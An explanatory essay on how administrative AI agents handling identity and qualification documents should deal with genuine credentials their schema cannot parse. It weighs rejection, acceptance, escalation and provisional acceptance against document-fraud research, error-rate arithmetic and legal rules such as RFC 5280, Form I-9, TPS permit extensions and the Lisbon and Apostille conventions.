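# What administrative AI agents should do with valid credentials their schema cannot parse

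## What happens when a document does not fit the schema

An administrative agent is an AI system that reads documents and makes or prepares decisions in an office procedure, such as a benefit claim, a residence registration or a hiring check. Most of what it reads are credentials, which are paper or digital records in which an issuer, such as a state, civil registry or university, vouches for a fact about a person, such as their identity, legal status or qualifications. To use a credential, the agent has to fit it into a schema, the fixed list of document types, issuers, fields and formats that its system can record. This usually works, but when it doesn't, the result is a parse failure, whether or not the document is genuine.

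Suppose a newcomer registers with a city office and uploads a birth certificate from the country she left. The certificate is genuine, but the district registry that issued it is not on the agent's list of issuers. It shows one name, because she has only one, and gives only the year 1968 as her date of birth, because nobody wrote down the day. The city's form requires both a family name and a given name, and its date box takes a day, a month and a year.

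### From image to decision

Accounts of document checking in quite different settings describe much the same sequence. In *What Actually Happens When a Passenger's Travel Documents Get Checked*, Kheffache (2026) describes how airline checks capture the document, read it, establish that it is genuine, decide whether the passenger may travel, and pass on the result. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for proving identity to online services, start with collecting the evidence, then check that it is authentic, accurate and still valid, and finally verify that the applicant is its rightful owner. They do not cover whether that person is entitled to anything. For an administrative agent, it helps to separate five steps: capture, identification of type and issuer, field extraction, validation, and decision.

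Capture produces an image or a file. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of identity-document fraud by Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), lists the usual kinds of damage to images, which are uneven light, blur, distorted perspective, and further loss when software resizes and recompresses the picture. A second photograph fixes most of these problems. But a digital credential can fail permanently at this stage. If the newcomer's country issued certificates as signed data files, and the agent's software could not read that format, uploading the file again would not help.

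The software next identifies the document's class, which determines the parsing rules and checks it applies, so a mistake here affects the later steps. In *Classification of Unseen Identity Documents for Document Forensics*, Eberhardinger, Takenaka and Maucher (2026) worked with a police collection of 21,826 documents from 155 countries, in 999 combinations of type and country. They point out that reference collections still have gaps because some countries supply no samples and some documents are rare or new. Their classifier turns each image into a string of numbers, finds the five most similar reference documents and takes a majority vote. Because this vote can only return a known class, the newcomer's certificate would be classified as whatever it most resembles, unless the developers had added a rule for declining to answer.

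A schema's list of issuers can have gaps even when the developer was careful. *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, the passport standard of the United Nations' civil aviation agency (ICAO), notes that the codes for Kosovo (KS and RKS) are in operational use although ISO 3166-1, the international list of country codes, does not contain them. If a developer loads the ISO list into the schema, it will have no entry for Kosovan passports.

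A new edition of a familiar document causes a worse failure. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), which the industry body uses to certify document-checking software, define a document type by country, class and revision, so a redesigned identity card is strictly a new type. Software that looks only at country and class (as the classifier of Eberhardinger and colleagues does, a limitation they acknowledge) may identify the card correctly, but compare it with the old design and find the hologram in the wrong place. The failure then appears at validation, where it looks like tampering.

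The newcomer's name and birth year fail at extraction, even though ICAO's rules allow for both. If a name does not divide into two parts, the issuing state may put the whole name in the primary identifier field, where a surname would normally go. Unknown parts of a birth date appear as Xs on the printed page and as filler characters (<) in the machine-readable zone, the lines of code that scanners read. A birth date known only as 1968 becomes 68<<<<. The software can still calculate the check digit, which guards against misreading. It multiplies the characters in turn by 7, 3 and 1, counting each filler as zero, then adds the products and keeps the remainder after dividing by 10. Here 6 × 7 + 8 × 3 = 66, so the check digit is 6.

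So the passport standard can accommodate someone like her. The core attributes that NIST recommends are less flexible. They include first name, last name and date of birth, and only the middle name may be missing. The city's form follows the same pattern. If a form rejects the entry, the failure is at least visible. Some software fills in a missing month and day automatically, so the register shows 1 January 1968, a date that appears on none of her papers and that the next office's system may well flag as a discrepancy.

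Validation mixes the question of whether a document is authentic with the question of whether it is good for the purpose at hand. An electronic passport provides strong evidence of authenticity. Its chip holds cryptographic material which, according to BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, ensures that an official body issued the document and that nobody has altered or cloned it. IATA's *Document is Scanned but the Passenger is Not Cleared. What's Next?* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, ranks a check of the chip's signature above any optical method. But the check needs a key that the verifier has reason to trust as the issuer's. Without that key, the system cannot tell a good signature from a bad one. "Unknown key" and "invalid signature" are different findings, but a carelessly written program reports both as an error.

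The second question often depends on rules that are not printed on the document. Kheffache gives several examples from air travel. Some countries require a document to be at least a certain number of days old. A passport can be valid at the gate and expire before landing, and an onward ticket can exempt its holder from a visa requirement. IATA adds the example of a traveller who needs no visa because they are married to a national of the destination country. The passport does not show the marriage, and a scanner that could read the marriage certificate would have to recognise every country's version, as well as registered partnerships, which some jurisdictions treat differently. In the newcomer's case, the unprinted rule might determine whether the city accepts certificates from her country as they are or only with a consulate's confirmation.

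Kheffache believes that fines and refused boardings come almost entirely from visas, permits and their conditions, rather than from passports. Kheffache gives no figures and manages a product that handles those documents. The claim is still plausible, because passports follow one standard while visas and permits follow many or none.

By the time the agent makes a decision, a failure at any earlier step has become an empty field or an error code. How the agent responds to it is a policy, even if nobody thought of it as one. For example, a developer who makes the family-name field mandatory, with no way around it, has already chosen to reject people with one name.

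### Parse failure as evidence

These failures all result from what the developers did or did not put into the system, so a parse failure is at most weak evidence about the document, and often none.

A parsing failure is evidence of forgery only to the extent that forged documents fail more often than genuine ones. Suppose 100 people present certificates from the newcomer's registry, 98 genuine and 2 forged. All 100 fail to parse because the registry is not on the list. Forgeries make up 2 in 100 of the failures, the same share as before the check, so the office has learned nothing about whether any particular certificate is forged.

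Some parsing failures are slightly stronger evidence of forgery, because forgers do invent issuers. The FIDO Alliance counts "fantasy" documents, from countries that do not exist, as a kind of counterfeit. Suppose, generously, that forgeries fail to parse three times as often as genuine documents, at 15 per cent rather than 5 per cent. Among 1,000 documents, 980 genuine and 20 forged, the office would then see 52 failures, of which 49 would be genuine documents and 3 would be forgeries.

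Forgers who plan ahead push the ratio the other way, since they copy what the software handles well. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground site that sold photorealistic passports and driving licences for about $15 each, good enough to pass identity checks on major platforms. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. A clean parse therefore doesn't prove that a document is authentic either. However, the ratio also depends on what the office does. If it became known that an office accepts whatever its agent cannot read, forgers would have a reason to produce unreadable documents, and a parse failure would become some evidence of forgery.

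If the system has a card's current design and that design includes a hologram, a card without one shows real evidence of forgery. Well-designed inspection software therefore records a failed check separately from a check that lacked the information to reach a result, and from one that the system does not support for this document. An agent that reports all of these as "not valid" leaves the office unable to tell whether the agent has found a suspicious document or a gap in its own list.

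### Counting the errors

A false reject is a genuine document turned away, and a false accept is a forged or invalid document let through. The FIDO Alliance measures false rejects as a share of genuine documents and false accepts as a share of false documents. If the software cannot extract the data from a genuine document on any permitted attempt, the Alliance counts this as a false reject, just as if the software had called the document a fake. From the applicant's side, this is surely the right way to count.

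Certification still has little bearing on the newcomer. To pass, a product must keep both rates below 10 per cent with a statistical margin, but the laboratory tests only the document types that the vendor has listed. The programme also excludes documents with too few security features and documents without a photograph, such as ordinary birth certificates.

The remaining measures apply to an agent that may abstain, or decline to give a verdict. Suppose it receives 100 documents, 88 genuine and 12 forged, and abstains on 20. It gets 4 of the other 80 wrong, rejecting 3 of 70 genuine documents and accepting 1 of 10 forged ones. Its false reject rate is therefore about 4 per cent and its false accept rate is 10 per cent. Coverage, the share of cases the agent decides, is 80 per cent. Selective risk, the error rate among those cases, is 4 in 80, or 5 per cent.

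Selective risk excludes the 20 abstentions, 18 of which concern genuine documents. If the office in practice treats "no verdict" as "no", it turns away 21 of the 88 genuine documents, about 24 per cent, while the agent's selective risk remains only 5 per cent.

The agent leaves a case undecided when its confidence falls below a set threshold. It then either abstains or escalates, which means abstaining and passing the case to a human reviewer to decide. With a higher threshold, the same agent might decide only 60 of the 100 cases and get 1 wrong. Selective risk drops below 2 per cent, but coverage drops to 60 per cent, and 40 people wait for a reviewer instead of 20. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a referral.

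None of this works well unless the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right. An agent that states 95 per cent confidence on each of 100 documents and is right about 95 of them is calibrated, but it can still be useless to the newcomer. If its 5 errors are on the only 5 documents from unlisted issuers, it is wrong about everyone in her position, and most thresholds would let all 5 errors through because it stated 95 per cent confidence in each.

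### Four responses

The agent could reject the certificate, so the newcomer has to come back with something the system can read. It could accept the certificate because it reasonably appears genuine, and register her. It could escalate, leaving the decision to a reviewer. Or it could investigate, for instance by looking for the registry's own records, and meanwhile accept the certificate provisionally, treating it as valid for a limited time or purpose.

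Existing practice already mixes these approaches. NIST allows trained "trusted referees" to make risk-based decisions when an applicant cannot meet the standard requirements. IATA suggests expert review for some unreadable documents. For others, it suggests that the passenger confirm the document exists and the airline record that confirmation.

Much of the disagreement between the four options is about facts. Rejection looks better the less often automated checks turn away genuine papers. Acceptance and escalation both require software that recognises when a document is unfamiliar instead of forcing it into the nearest class. Escalation also requires agents to hand over at the right moment, which training may or may not be able to instil, and a reviewer who judges better than the agent did. Provisional acceptance depends on whether an investigation can settle the matter before the time runs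 out. The facts don't settle whether the harm of a mistake in the meantime should fall on the newcomer, who has no registration, or on the office, which may have a forged entry in its register.

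## The case for rejecting what cannot be validated

The case for rejection rests mostly on the fact that a forger can choose which document to present, while the newcomer cannot. Her birth certificate came from the district where she was born, and if the city's agent cannot read it, she has no other. If an office checks passports closely but accepts unfamiliar certificates on sight, a sensible forger will switch from passports to certificates, preferably from a registry so obscure that nobody in the office knows what a genuine one looks like.

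People who work on document security take it for granted that attackers adapt to defences. Das and colleagues write in their July 2026 survey that researchers usually fix the types of attack in their tests beforehand, whereas "real adversaries adapt to deployed countermeasures". NIST lets a service offer applicants several ways to prove their identity, but the service must design them to give "comparable assurance in aggregate", which makes sense if attackers will look for the easiest route.

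Suppose an office receives 1,000 documents a month. Thirty are genuine but unfamiliar to its agent. Twenty are forgeries, of which 19 imitate familiar documents and 1 imitates an unfamiliar one. The agent catches nine in ten forgeries of familiar documents. If the office rejects everything unfamiliar, about 2 forgeries get through and 30 people with genuine documents are refused. If it accepts everything unfamiliar, about 3 forgeries get through and those 30 people are accepted. Stopping one more forgery does not justify 30 wrongful refusals.

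Now suppose the forgers learn which rule the office follows. Under the lenient rule, all 20 switch to unfamiliar documents and get through. Under the strict rule, they all imitate familiar documents, and 2 get through. Rejection now stops 18 forgeries for the same 30 refusals, so it is worthwhile if accepting a forgery does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as turning away a genuine applicant. Before the forgers adapted, it had to do more than 30 times as much.

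In practice they won't all switch. A birth certificate has to fit the person presenting it, and usually that person's passport, so a certificate from an obscure registry on another continent is no use to many of a forger's clients. But a lenient rule may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the example leaves them out.

### Forgeries of documents nobody knows

Obscure documents used to have some protection because imitating them took work. Das and colleagues describe how general-purpose AI models can now help a forger recover a blank template from a picture of a card, including its layout, background and approximate style. The forger then adds a name and a photograph. Such pictures are often public, and the researchers took some of the layouts for their own experiment from PRADO, the EU's online register of authentic documents.

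The researchers made 140 fake cards, printed them on plastic and photographed them with four devices, producing 560 images. They added 136 images of genuine documents and ran nine publicly available models on the whole set, none of them trained on these templates. At their ordinary settings, the models accepted 24 to 37 per cent of the forged images. When the researchers tightened the thresholds so that only 1 per cent of forgeries got through, every model rejected more than 70 per cent of the genuine documents.

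This stress test used few genuine documents and repeated photographs of the same cards, and its general-purpose models (versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5) date from 2025. It still supports part of the strict view, since an office would be unwise to accept an unfamiliar card just because such a model classified it as genuine. But the models' rejections were no more reliable than their acceptances.

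Results on new countries vary. In two competitions that Das and colleagues cite, detectors had equal error rates of about 22 and 11 per cent on document collections they had not trained on. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common.) Another system, trained only on American identity cards, classified the layouts of unseen Canadian cards with 99.8 per cent accuracy. It also found 276 frauds among 20,448 Canadian cards, 222 of which the existing detectors had missed. Going from American cards to Canadian ones is presumably easy, and going to a handwritten certificate from a district registry would be much harder.

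The survey's finding on scripts also supports rejection. In 200 attempts to insert text into identity documents, image generators produced correct characters in 98 per cent of English fields, 12 per cent of Chinese fields and 6 per cent of Bengali fields. An agent that does not check the script would miss broken letters that any reader of Bengali would notice, so forgers benefit most when a document uses a script the office does not know well.

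### Invented issuers

A forger does not need a real issuer to imitate. The European Commission's *Information concerning the non-exhaustive list of known fantasy and camouflage passports* (2023) lists documents on which member states may not place a visa. Fantasy passports are issued by private organisations, individuals, sects or population groups, and the list includes those of the Principality of Sealand, the Conch Republic and the Dominion of Melchizedek. Camouflage passports bear the name of a state that no longer exists, such as Rhodesia, Zaire or British Honduras.

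In *The Mice that Roared*, Bellezit (2026) reports that the August 2025 edition lists 152 sources of fantasy documents, 27 former states and four territories without international recognition. Some of these documents have done harm. Bellezit notes that passports from Sealand, a former military platform in British waters, featured in a money-laundering scandal around 2000.

The list cannot be complete. *Decision No 1105/2011/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires the Commission to compile it for information, from cases that member states report. A micronation founded last month will not be on it. An office that accepts every issuer not on the list will accept that micronation's passport, while an office that accepts only issuers it has approved will not. This is probably the best argument for a closed list of accepted documents.

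An agent that uses the Commission's list, by contrast, rejects a Sealand passport because officials have identified Sealand as a fantasy issuer. Bellezit says that inclusion on the list rests on "one fact: notoriety". The newcomer's registry is obscure rather than notorious. Bellezit also questions whether the groups on the list could challenge it in court.

An agent that applied the list mechanically would also reject valid birth certificates. The list's fantasy section includes "Texas", "Alaska" and "Newfoundland and Labrador", which issue valid birth certificates but not passports. Its camouflage section includes the USSR. Someone born in Leningrad in 1968 may well have a Soviet birth certificate, which is still a record of the birth even though a Soviet passport can no longer be used to cross a border.

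European governments sort genuine travel documents into three categories. The Belgian Immigration Office's *List of recognised travel documents* explains that in the EU's tables, green means a member state recognises the document, red means it does not, and yellow means it has taken no position. A schema with only "accepted" and "not accepted" must record a yellow document as one or the other.

### The precedent from digital certificates

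The closest technical precedent for rejection comes from digital certificates, the signed files that let a browser, for example, check that a website controls a particular cryptographic key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (RFC 5280; Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for these certificates, lets issuers add fields called extensions, each marked critical or non-critical. Software must reject a certificate containing a critical extension that it does not recognise or cannot process, but it may ignore a non-critical extension that it does not recognise.

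A medical chamber might issue a doctor a certificate for signing documents electronically. The chamber has several signing keys, so it includes an authority key identifier, an extension that shows which key it used. The standard requires issuers to mark this extension non-critical, so software that does not recognise it can skip it and try the chamber's keys in turn until one verifies the certificate's signature. This takes a little longer but does not change what the certificate means.

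Suppose the chamber adds an extension of its own design that limits the certificate to prescriptions, and marks it critical. The doctor uses the key to sign a disability statement, which the patient sends to a benefits office. The office's software verifies the signature, the name and the certificate's dates, but does not recognise the extension. Because the extension is critical, the software must reject the certificate. If it skipped the extension, the office would unknowingly accept the signature for a purpose the chamber had ruled out.

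The standard has a similar rule for names. If an issuer leaves the ordinary name field empty and puts the holder's name only in an extension for alternative names, it must mark that extension critical. Otherwise, software that skipped the extension would find no name for the holder.

Paper documents also contain both kinds of information. Like the key identifier, the registry's file number on the newcomer's certificate helps someone find the record but does not change what the certificate means. A stamp across the corner may be a receipt for a fee, or it may state that the copy is invalid without a court's confirmation. An agent that cannot read the stamp cannot tell which, and on the strict view it should assume that the stamp affects the certificate's validity.

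RFC 5280 requires software to reject a certificate over an extension it cannot read only if that extension is marked critical. The issuer makes that decision, since it knows what the extension means, and the default is non-critical. The standard also warns issuers that critical extensions may prevent wider use of their certificates. An office that treats every unreadable extension as critical takes over the issuer's decision and reverses the default. RFC 5280 also lets software compare unfamiliar types of name, byte for byte if necessary, without understanding them.

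The precedent is stronger for the newcomer's other problem, the unlisted issuer. As with passport chips, the software needs a key it already trusts, and no extension changes that. But a website whose certificate fails can often get another from a different issuer the same day, while the newcomer has no other issuer to turn to because only one registry recorded the birth.

### Rules that place the burden on the document

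NIST's current guidelines on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4 (July 2025), require a service to confirm that identity evidence is in the correct format and complete for its type, shows no signs of tampering, and has physical or digital security features, and that the data needed to establish its authenticity are accurate. A certificate from an unknown registry fails the first check, even if nothing about it looks suspicious, because nobody at the service knows the correct format. The service must also document which types of evidence it accepts and why each is strong enough, so a closed list is a deliberate safeguard.

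NIST caps the false accept and false reject rates of automated document checks at 10 per cent each, but calculates them only from documents that the software has processed. A genuine certificate that the software rejects as unsupported may not be counted, so a service could meet the limit while rejecting every certificate from the newcomer's country.

Banks work under a harsher rule, set out in the Recommendations against money laundering from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body (FATF, 2012). FATF adopted them in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026. Under Recommendation 10, countries should require banks to verify each customer's identity from reliable, independent documents, data or information. A bank that cannot do this must not open the account or carry out the transaction, and it should consider filing a suspicious transaction report. When the only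 problem is that the bank's agent does not recognize a registry, such a report would cast suspicion on the customer because of a gap in the bank's list.

Commercial software can distinguish documents it cannot check from suspected forgeries. Entrust's *Document report*, the technical guide to a document-checking product, explains that customers choose which countries and document types to accept. The check returns "rejected", meaning it cannot continue, for a document outside that selection or a blurred photograph. It returns "suspected" for a suspected forgery and "caution" for a lesser problem, such as a name that differs from the one the applicant gave.

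However, all three give the same overall result, "consider", so an agent that passes on only that word loses the distinction between them. The check for supported documents also combines several reasons for refusal. Entrust may not support the document, the customer may have excluded it, or the issuing country may be under comprehensive US sanctions.

The guide's suggested next steps favour the wrong person. They include referral to a manual review team for a suspected forgery, but for an unsupported document the only suggestion is to verify that the document is supported. Unless the customer arranges something else, a person with a suspicious passport may get a manual review while the newcomer with an unsupported document may not.

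Her partial birth date could cause her more trouble even on a passport from a supported country. Entrust checks whether the date has the expected length and format for the document type and lists a failure under "suspected". If the rule for that passport allowed only full dates, a genuine passport showing just 1968 could be flagged as a possible forgery.

### Refusing the paper and refusing the person

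NIST pairs its strict rules on evidence with duties to the applicant. A service should accept several types and combinations of evidence. It must give applicants a way to resolve failed checks that is easy to find and use, and assess whether it works. NIST also encourages services to allow "applicant references", people who have proved their own identity to at least the same standard and can vouch for an applicant who lacks sufficient documents. Under these rules, an office can refuse the newcomer's certificate and still help her prove who she is.

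FATF's rule likewise concerns whether the bank can verify the customer, and it doesn't require any particular document. FATF (2025) changed its standards to support financial inclusion, in an announcement that put the number of people without a bank account at about 1.4 billion. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. AML Analytics' *FATF publishes new guidance on financial inclusion and AML/CFT measures* (2025) summarises the guidance that followed in June. In one example, asylum seekers in Sweden can open accounts with confirmation of their identity from the migration authorities. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said that in most cases the people whom banks exclude "are not higher risk".

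Rejecting a document is therefore much easier to defend when the applicant can prove the same fact in another way and no law obliges the office to accept the document. If the newcomer can use her passport instead, she loses only a morning. If the city requires a birth certificate, she has no way to qualify, because a fresh copy would come from the same unlisted registry. A forger whose obscure certificate fails can return with a fake of a document the software can parse, and at NIST's limit, up to one in ten such fakes would get through.

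The newcomer also needs to know why the office refused her certificate. NIST requires services to prevent failed applicants from learning which of their details match official records, since fraudsters use such hints to clean up stolen data. But the office can tell her that the registry is not on its list without revealing anything about anyone's records. The same explanation teaches a forger to avoid unlisted registries, but a strict office wants forgers to avoid them anyway.

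Rejection also makes applicants bear the consequences of the agent's gaps in knowledge. If the office refuses a genuine certificate, the newcomer has to pay for travel and new papers and may go weeks without registration, while the office loses almost nothing and has little reason to find out how often this happens. Das and colleagues warn that poor coverage of some regions, languages and scripts can lead to systematic errors that become visible only after a system is in use. Wrongful refusals would then repeatedly affect the same groups of applicants.

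Filling the gaps may be easier than it sounds, at least for identity cards. Das and colleagues report an experiment with real cards from Chile, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador, in which cards from 50 people in a new country were enough to bring a detector's average equal error rate down to about 3 per cent. The experiment tested the detector only against printed copies and photographs of screens, and a district birth certificate has far fewer security features to check. Even so, an office that logged its rejections by issuer could see which documents it rejected most often and start with those.

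## The case for accepting what reasonably appears genuine

An office that logs its wrongful refusals still has little reason to act on the log as long as applicants bear the consequences. People who favour acceptance want to shift that burden to the office. They think an agent should accept a document that looks genuine and seems to belong to the person presenting it, unless the office can point to a defect. The newcomer's certificate has a seal, a registrar's signature and an entry number, and the name matches her passport. The only thing against it is that the registry is missing from a list the city wrote.

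### Who should pay for the gap

The argument depends on most people with unfamiliar papers being honest, and how large that majority must be depends on the harm of each kind of error. If a share p of the unfamiliar documents is genuine and the office must treat them all alike, accepting them does less harm than rejecting them as long as a false accept is less than p/(1 − p) times as harmful as a false reject. That limit is 19 times if 95 per cent of the documents are genuine, and 4 times if 80 per cent are. An office could therefore accept an unfamiliar certificate for a library card under almost any plausible assumption, but it would need a much higher share of genuine documents before accepting one for a passport.

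An office would have to measure what share of the credentials its agent cannot parse are genuine. The share is probably high for birth certificates from small registries, though a lenient rule would lower it if forgers learned of the rule.

Another argument for acceptance is that whoever chose the schema should bear the burden of its gaps, mainly because nobody else can close them. Suppose 40 people a year bring certificates from the newcomer's registry, and each refusal takes the applicant three days of errands to resolve. Adding the registry to the list would take a clerk two days, once. Rejection then takes up 120 days of applicants' time every year, but the office loses none of that time, so it never gets round to adding the registry. If the office had to accept the certificates unless it could show what was wrong with them, it would have to deal with any forgeries itself, which would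 give it a reason to spend the two days.

This argument is about the burden of proof, or who has to resolve doubt about whether the certificate is genuine. Several bodies of law already put at least part of that burden on the institution that reads the document.

### The American hiring rule

US employers have worked under a rule like this since 1986. Every new employee must prove their identity and permission to work, and the employer records the documents on Form I-9. The employee chooses from published lists, presenting either one document that proves both, such as a US passport or a work permit, or two that prove one each, such as a driving licence and a Social Security card. Under the immigration statute, the employer has examined a document properly if it "reasonably appears on its face to be genuine". The document must also appear to relate to the person presenting it. An employer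 who accepts a convincing forgery in good faith has complied with the examination rule.

Employers also cannot request specific documents, or refuse valid ones, because of national origin or citizenship status, according to the National Law Review's summary of the anti-discrimination provision. But since 1996, a demand for extra papers has violated the provision only if the employer intends to discriminate, and that intent is hard to find when the demand results from a drop-down menu with too few entries.

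*How to Avoid Unlawful Discrimination and Other Form I-9 Violations*, a December 2023 fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Justice and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), tells employers who use hiring software that they must be able to enter any acceptable document an employee chooses to present, including certain receipts. So if the program has no entry for a document the law accepts, the fault is in the program.

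The fact sheet also covers the newcomer's name. An employee with only one name must be able to enter it in the last-name field and put "Unknown" in the first-name field. This lets her complete the form, but the record then suggests that she has a first name that is unknown. Employees must be able to leave optional fields blank where the rules permit, and employers must not use software that auto-corrects entries or predicts text. A program that turned "1968" into 1 January 1968 in a hiring form would presumably break that rule.

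In its fact sheet, the Department of Justice says that employers must accommodate every acceptable document and should set up a way to complete the form outside the program for cases the program cannot handle. It also warns employers against programs that create needless obstacles to starting work, for example by requiring a Social Security number before a new employee can be added to the payroll.

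The employer remains responsible for all this. The government does not certify I-9 software, and buyers should be suspicious of any vendor that claims its endorsement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that commercial programs may lack the correction and audit trail functions employers need, so an employer can end up in breach by buying the wrong product. The fact sheet is guidance and doesn't claim to settle every legal question, but it comes about as close as any official text to the principle that whoever chooses the schema is responsible for its gaps.

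### A work permit that expired in 2018

A valid document can also look expired, even to a careful reader. Temporary Protected Status (TPS) lets people already in the United States live and work there for a limited period when war or disaster makes their own country unsafe. Many Salvadorans with TPS carry work permits whose printed dates passed years ago. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, extended some of these permits to 9 March 2026, including cards printed with the expiry date 9 March 2018.

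USCIS, which issues the cards, later extended them to 9 September 2026 for people whose renewal applications were still pending. An employer had to check that the card carried category code A12 or C19 and one of eight listed expiry dates, and that the worker had a USCIS notice of the extension. The employer then entered 9 September 2026 as the expiry date on Form I-9, instead of the date printed on the card, and added a note. An agent that compared the printed date with the current date would have rejected all of these workers.

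The substitute date then passed too. On 9 September USCIS announced that it would decide about El Salvador "at the appropriate time" and that Salvadorans with TPS would keep their work authorization until then. BAL's *Salvadoran nationals under TPS protection maintain work authorization pending further USCIS guidance* (2026), a law firm's alert, advises employers to keep copies of the announcement with their forms. The announcement gives no new end date, so a program that requires one has no correct date to record. PBS News' *How a cryptic message from the Trump administration is keeping these TPS...* (2026) reports that by December the status of more than 270,000 people was uncertain because the government had neither extended nor ended their countries' protection.

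The law firm Seyfarth reports that USCIS told Haitian workers to write "as per court order" where the form asks for an expiry date, while their employers entered 15 March 2026 in their own section. An ordinary date field would reject the workers' entry. A correct schema could also become outdated within days. In July 2026, after a Supreme Court ruling on TPS, the official date for permits from several countries moved from 10 July to 17 July and then to various dates later in the month, according to a running chart by Littler (2026), another law firm.

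For most other work permits, the printed date now matters much more than it did. Until October 2025, workers in many categories who applied on time to renew a permit could keep working for up to 540 days past its printed date while USCIS processed the application. The Department of Homeland Security's interim rule, *Removal of the Automatic Extension of Employment Authorization Documents* (2025), ended this for applications filed on or after 30 October 2025. Seven holders of H-4 visas (for the families of certain foreign workers) challenged the rule, and a federal district court set it aside in September 2026, the Indian newspaper Jagran reported in *सात H-4 वीजा धारकों की बड़ी जीत* (2026). A month later the Department reissued the change as a final rule, effective 14 October.

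In *Your Work Permit No Longer Extends Itself*, the immigration lawyer Lerner (2026) explains that the 540-day extension still applies to qualifying renewal applications filed before 30 October 2025, and that Federal Register notices and other laws can still extend permits. Suppose two workers in the same category hold permits that expired on 31 January 2026. One applied for renewal on 20 October 2025 and, if USCIS still hasn't decided, can work until 25 July 2027. The other applied on 5 November and lost authorization when the permit expired. Their cards look alike, so the employer can tell them apart only by the receipt notice, Form I-797C, which makes the earlier applicant's expired card count as unexpired.

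The change also makes applicants bear the consequences of delay. If USCIS is slow, an applicant now loses her job the day after her card expires, whereas the old rule let her keep it for up to a year and a half. According to Law360's *DHS Finalizes Rule Ending Automatic Work Permit Extensions*, the Department wanted to vet people fully before granting them more time, and it rejected objections that they would lose their work authorization. *Legal Action Against Trump Administration Over Work Permit Renewals* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that two asylum seekers and three non-profit organisations sued on 2 December to bring the extensions back.

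Conversely, some permits look valid even though the Department has revoked or invalidated them (Littler, 2026). Since August 2026, employers who use E-Verify, the government's online system for checking work authorization, have received reports of invalidated permits in several more categories. Defenders of acceptance can reasonably answer that the issuer knows about the revocation and the employer doesn't, so the employer should accept the card until the issuer reports otherwise. But this answer works only for employers the issuer can reach. Judging the Salvadoran cards also depended on outside information, so an agent that accepted one dated 2018 because the hologram looked right would have been correct only by luck.

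### Degrees and the duty to show a difference

University admissions went through a similar shift decades ago. Offices that assessed foreign qualifications used to compare curricula and reading lists in detail to check for equivalence. The Lisbon Recognition Convention of 1997, a treaty of the Council of Europe and UNESCO, puts the burden of proof on the state assessing the degree. *Substantial differences*, a brochure on the treaty, quotes its central rule for degrees, which requires each state to recognise qualifications from the others unless it can show a substantial difference.

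The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications* (1997) explicitly puts the burden of proof on the authority, which must show that an applicant falls short of the requirements. The authority must give reasons for a refusal, but not for a decision in the applicant's favour. An admissions agent that returned "qualification not found" would have given no reason, since the message describes only the agent's table, not the qualification.

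Suppose an applicant has a school-leaving certificate that entitles her to enter university at home after eleven years of school, and the agent's rule requires twelve. The Council of Europe asks authorities to look at the merits of the individual qualification as far as possible, instead of automatically comparing lengths of study, which is what this rule does. The missing year might still matter, for instance if she never studied the mathematics she needs for her course. But if the university wants to refuse her, it has to find out what the eleven years covered and explain why the gap is substantial.

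Lantero, a speaker at a conference described in EUA's *Towards greater mobility within the European HE area*, called fair recognition a person's right. *Substantial difference*, a presentation on the Convention, argues that the older search for equivalence causes delays and that the newer approach helps both the applicant and the assessor. The newer approach does seem to help when the assessor has discretion. The benefit is less obvious for an agent, which can compare two tables in a second but may struggle to judge whether a difference is substantial.

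The Lisbon Recognition Convention Committee Bureau's *Newsletter* (2026) announced a survey of how authorities apply the test in practice, with data collection due to start in the last quarter of the year. The Bureau wants the questionnaire to capture the criteria authorities actually use, including those that may fall short of good practice.

The treaty concerns the worth of a qualification more than the authenticity of a diploma, so an admissions office can ask for documentary proof before the presumption applies. Applicants must supply correct information in good faith. According to the Council of Europe, fair treatment can still end in refusal, because there is no right to recognition "at any price".

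### What an apostille proves

The newcomer's birth certificate falls under different rules. Traditionally, a foreign public document had to go through a chain of officials, each confirming the previous one's signature, and end at a consulate. The Apostille Convention of 1961, which now has more than 120 member states, replaced this chain with a single certificate, the apostille, issued by an authority in the document's country of origin. If the treaty is in force between the two countries, the city may ask for an apostille but not for a consulate's confirmation.

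An apostille certifies the authenticity of a document's signature, the capacity in which the signatory acted and, where relevant, whose seal or stamp the document bears. This is almost exactly the information the city's agent lacks. The agent does not recognize the district registry, but it can look up the national authority that confirms the registrar's capacity. To read apostilles, the agent needs a list of the authorities that issue them, which is far shorter than a list of every registry. Each authority must also keep a register of its apostilles and, on request, confirm whether a given one matches its records.

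The apostille authenticates the signature on the certificate but doesn't verify what the certificate records. The signature is still authentic if the registrar wrote down the wrong year or took a bribe to invent a birth. An apostille can prove even less when a notary is involved. Someone with a fake diploma may have a notary certify a copy and then obtain an apostille for the notary's signature. The result looks official, but all anyone has confirmed is that a real notary signed it.

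Within the European Union, Regulation 2016/1191 goes further: authorities in one member state must accept public documents from another on matters such as birth, marriage, residence and nationality without an apostille. If the receiving authority has a reasonable doubt about a document's authenticity, it compares the document with the models in a shared EU system and, if the doubt remains, asks the issuing authority through that system. The reply is due within five working days, or ten if a central authority handles the request. If nobody confirms that the document is authentic, the receiving authority need not process it.

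So the Regulation requires the office to take the first step and gives it a means of doing so. It doesn't oblige the office to recognise the legal effects of what the document records. Even if a marriage certificate is authentic, the marriage may have no legal effect in the country where the couple present the certificate. The Regulation also excludes documents from outside the EU, even when a member state has certified a copy.

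### Where the duties stop

Critics of acceptance can fairly object that all these duties cover only certain documents. The American rule applies to documents on the government's lists, which don't include foreign birth certificates, so the newcomer could not use hers for Form I-9 however genuine it looked. Lisbon, the Apostille Convention and the EU Regulation protect documents from participating states. Within those limits, some public body has already decided which issuers to trust. None of these laws requires a city to accept every plausible certificate regardless of where it was issued.

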